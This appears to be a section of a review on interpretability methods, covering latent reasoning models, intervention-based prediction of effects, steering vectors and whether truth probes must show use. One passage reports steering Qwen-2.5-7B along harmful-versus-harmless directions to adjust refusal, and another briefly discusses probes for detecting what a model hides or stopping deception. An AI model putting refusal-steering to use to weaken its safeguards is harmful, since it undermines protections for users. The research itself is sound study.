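In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) applied several interventions to latent reasoning models, which work through a problem in their activations instead of writing out the steps. Before answering, such a model produces a series of activations called latent thoughts, using each as the input for the next. Earlier researchers had decoded these thoughts and found what looked like a search through alternative routes on a graph, or the intermediate results of a calculation.

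Aswal and colleagues trained two latent reasoning designs, Coconut and CODI, from the small language model GPT-2. They also trained a control on the same schedule as Coconut, but with learned filler tokens in place of the loop that feeds each thought into the next. The control showed the same signs of searching a graph as Coconut, and its thoughts matched correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. So these patterns couldn't have come from something that only the latent reasoning models had.

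The researchers then removed the thoughts altogether and measured accuracy on puzzles about routes through a graph and on arithmetic problems:

| Model | Graph puzzles | Graph puzzles, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with an altered training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
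| Control with filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Without its thoughts, Coconut lost most of its accuracy in arithmetic but little on the graph puzzles, where the thoughts had looked most like a search. The models were trained separately for each task, so the difference may come partly from the training.

The second row shows a gap in Harding's test for use. Removing the thoughts improved that model's arithmetic by about eight percentage points. The thoughts were clearly affecting the answers, but they fail the test because removing them didn't make the output worse. To find out whether a model depends on some information, researchers should probably count any consistent change in the output, and ask separately whether the change is an improvement.

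A model that does well without its thoughts may still use them when they are present, because it may have another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran each model on one question and on a partner question with a different answer, then copied activations from the first run into the second. They measured recovery as

recovery = 1 − (difference from the first output after copying / difference before copying)

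For example, if copying reduces the difference from 2.0 to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. On the graph puzzles, copying the thoughts recovered nothing, but copying the activations for the question worked well. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together gave the best recovery in three of the four models.

In another experiment, Aswal and colleagues found the directions in which small changes to a thought had the largest effect on the model's error. They multiplied the part of the thought along these directions by α, trying values up to 100, and kept the rest unchanged. If the thought is h = (2, 1) and its part along these directions is (1.5, 1.5), then α = 0 gives (0.5, −0.5), the removal described earlier, and α = 2 gives (3.5, 2.5).

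Setting α to 0 didn't reduce accuracy on the graph puzzles. But when α was large, Coconut and the control changed their answers significantly more often than when the researchers amplified random directions by the same amount. Aswal and colleagues conclude that whether a model uses a thought is a matter of degree. One possible objection is that a thought amplified fifty times never occurs in normal operation, so the result shows what an intervention can make the model do rather than what it normally does. Aswal and colleagues also warn that interventions can push a model outside its normal range.

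The arithmetic results support the sceptic's caution, because amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying the sensitive ones. Changed answers after amplification were therefore no evidence that a direction was special. Removing directions distinguished the two groups much better. Accuracy fell in every model when the researchers removed the sensitive directions and didn't fall when they removed random ones.

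### Predicting what an intervention will do

It is a stronger test of what a researcher knows about a model to ask her to predict how much an intervention will change the output. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proposes a general method for making and checking such predictions. It starts from the equation

y = Ax + r

Each row of A describes one intervention by listing how strongly it pushes each component of the model. The unknown effects of the components are in x, the measured changes in the output are in y, and r is whatever the prediction misses. (Erramilli writes w for this last term, but w already stands for a probe's weights here.)

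Suppose a researcher pushes two components forward by one unit each, and the model's preference for a certain answer rises by 5. When she pushes the first forward and the second back by one unit, it rises by 1. If the effects add, they are 3 and 2, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. She can now predict that pushing the first forward by two units and the second by one will raise the preference by 8. Erramilli calls an intervention like this "held out", by analogy with held-out examples, because it wasn't used to estimate the effects. If the preference rises by 8.1, the researcher's estimates are good enough for most purposes. If it rises by 11, she may have left out an interaction between the components.

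The size of the push also matters. With a large push, effects in the model no longer simply add up, while dividing the response by the size of a very small push magnifies any error in measuring that response.

One of Erramilli's tests of interactions used networks that the Tracr compiler had built from short programs. One program detects when the symbol A is followed by B, and the compiler stores the result in known entries of the activation. Setting those entries to zero ruined the network's output, which showed that the network used them. Erramilli then rebuilt the entries from two simpler facts, whether the previous symbol was A and whether the current one was B, and wrote the rebuilt values back into the activation.

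When he rebuilt the values by adding the contributions of the two facts, the output's R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, recovered only to about 0.55. When he also included their product, which is 1 only if both facts hold, R² returned to 1.00. In one version of the program, the values rebuilt by addition had an R² of 0.93 against the true entries before he wrote them back. This R² was high because the values were nearly right in the common case where there was no AB. They missed the rare case that the program was meant to detect, an error that was much clearer in the output.

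Erramilli tested GPT-2-small, a network that was trained rather than compiled. In the prompts, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a book to somebody, and the model should continue with "Bob". Earlier researchers had identified three main attention heads and eight backup heads that promote the right name, and two heads that work against names the model is copying. Erramilli measured the margin by which GPT-2 preferred "Bob" to "Alice". In one set of prompts, removing the main heads reduced this margin by 0.463, and removing the backups reduced it by 0.350. Removing both groups together reduced it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate reductions, 0.813.

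On held-out combinations of removed heads, predictions based on separate effects had an average error of 0.386. Allowing for an interaction between the main and backup heads lowered the error to 0.377, while allowing for an interaction between the main heads and the heads that oppose copying lowered it to 0.259. The opposing heads have much less to suppress once the main heads are gone, so removing them as well makes little difference.

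In the larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli pushed the activations along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. He then measured how strongly the model preferred the opening words of a refusal. A simple sum of the eight pushes' effects predicted this preference with an R² of 0.983 on held-out combinations, new prompts and a new size of push. Adding all 28 interactions between pairs of layers didn't detectably improve the predictions.

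Predictions this accurate are useful to someone who wants to adjust how readily a model refuses. They don't show that any of the eight directions represents harmfulness, and Erramilli says he can't tell from the Qwen experiment whether he has recovered the model's mechanism. He thinks a researcher needs an independent reference, such as a compiled program, to check that.

### How an intervention can mislead

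Removing a component can lead researchers to underestimate how much a model uses it. A researcher who removed only GPT-2's backup heads would find a modest effect and might not realize how much the model relies on them when the main heads fail. An intervention can also overstate a component's role. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped zebra finches from singing properly, while permanent damage to the same region caused only temporary problems. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that depended on the region, so its effect exaggerated the region's own contribution to singing.

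Some edits also create activations that a model never produces. One version of the compiled AB detector has separate entries for "true" and "false". Erramilli set both to zero, a combination that never occurs when the program runs, and the R² of the output fell to −0.51, which is worse than always guessing the average. He treats the part below zero as an artifact of the edit. It does not show that the detector had been harmful or that its entries had some further function. Replacing a component with its average value often disturbs the model less. Erramilli tried both methods in GPT-2, and they ranked the interactions in the same order.

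Steering can also have the desired effect for the wrong reason. Erramilli trained a small transformer on sequences produced by two independent hidden processes, then tried to steer its estimate of the first. Steering with a direction that deliberately mixed the two reduced the average squared error for the first process from 25.02 to 4.81, close to the 3.56 he achieved with an accurate direction. But it also disturbed the model's estimate of the second process, whose movement rose from 0.037 to 0.079, so checking only the first estimate would have made the steering look successful.

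Joshi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about steering vectors for honesty or politeness. If adding αv changes how honest a model's answers are, researchers can use v to control honesty, but this doesn't show that the model uses v to represent honesty when nobody is steering it. The vector may mix several concepts, or it may change the answers through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. The evidence would be stronger if the same direction worked on very different prompts, left other behavior unchanged, and had effects that combined as expected with those of other edits.

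Joshi and colleagues also looked at how often interpretability papers claim more than their methods can support. They ranked methods and claims on three levels, from correlation through intervention to what would have happened in a particular case. A language model classified 186 claims from 50 papers, and 53.5% of the claims used words that could suggest a higher level than the method reached. A typical example is a probing result described with the verb "encodes".

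This figure depends on reading such verbs literally, but many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode something. When Joshi and colleagues allowed the most conventional phrases, the share fell to 47.0%. Seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. The study measures how readers might misunderstand the papers, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

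Hu and colleagues try to prevent such misunderstandings by separating the questions that an experiment can answer. First, a researcher should treat her choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a direction or a group of heads, as a hypothesis. Next, she should ask whether the model uses the information she has decoded there. She should then ask what the component does with that information, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same across tasks or retrained networks. How she measures affects every answer, and the answers may lead her to revise her first choice and go through the questions again.

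For probes, the most useful of these distinctions is between being causally relevant and having a particular causal role. Suppose removing a truth direction makes a model's answers worse. The direction might give the later layers information about whether the statement is true, or about whether its subject is well known. To decide between these explanations, the researcher has to work out what each predicts. If the model uses the direction to judge truth, reversing it should make the model accept "Penguins can fly" and reject "Paris is the capital of France". If the direction marks well-known subjects, reversing it should make the model less certain about both.

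Hu and colleagues report no experiments of their own and don't say how much evidence is enough at each stage. They also call information "represented" when it is merely decodable, though Harding says decodability isn't enough for representation. A reader comparing the two papers has to check how each uses the word before deciding whether they disagree.

### Whether a measurement has to show use

A probe can measure a model's internal state even without an intervention. Similarly, a thermometer measures the temperature of a lake whatever effects that temperature has, and people can trust the reading without first investigating those effects.

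In Erramilli's experiment with two hidden processes, anyone who knows how the processes work can calculate what an ideal observer should conclude from each sequence. Before steering anything, Erramilli compared a linear probe's readings with these known values and found that it recovered the quantity for the first process with an R² of about 0.99. This is good evidence that the activations contain the quantity in a linear form, and it would be even if the later layers ignored it.

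A truth probe's score might measure any of four things: position along w, decodable information, a representation that the network uses, or a belief. Only the last two are defined partly by use, so a probe can be a valid measure of either of the first two without any intervention on the model. Requiring an intervention in every case assumes that every probe is meant to measure a used representation or a belief.

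Physicists wouldn't call something temperature if it had nothing to do with which way heat flows, so one could reply that the thermometer is no exception. But the water in a particular lake doesn't have to heat or cool anything for a thermometer to measure its temperature correctly. Belief seems to work the same way. A belief has to be the kind of state that can guide what a model does, but a model may believe that Paris is the capital of France during a conversation about cooking, where the belief makes no difference.

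If that is right, a researcher needs to intervene only when validating the probe, to show that the direction it reads affects the model's answers the way a belief would. After that, she can rely on the score alone until the model changes. If the layers above the probe change, she would have to repeat the intervention, because the score wouldn't show whether the model had stopped using the information. A probe meant to measure only what information can be decoded at its layer would not need a new test after such a change.

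Another reply is that people could trust thermometers only because they had intervened, by heating water and seeing the reading rise. This is a fair point about calibration, but heating the water tests whether the reading depends on the temperature, whereas editing an activation tests whether the model's output depends on the state. The closest equivalent of heating the water would be to change what the model represents as true, for instance by putting convincing evidence in the prompt, and check that the probe's score changes accordingly.

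The critics are right about how people use probes in practice. Most researchers who train a truth probe want to know what the model will say or do, or what it is hiding, rather than an activation's position along w. For that, they often need the model to be using the information. An engineer who plans to stop the deception by removing w needs evidence of this use, but an auditor choosing which conversations to read first does not.

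An intervention can also help show which quantity a probe measures. When Erramilli steered a transformer using different estimates, the probe's estimates sometimes worked slightly better than the exact values an ideal observer would calculate. He suggests that the probe may be closer to the transformer's actual state, which may differ slightly from an ideal observer's. Some of the probe's small apparent errors, measured against the exact values, may therefore have been accurate readings of a model that was slightly wrong.
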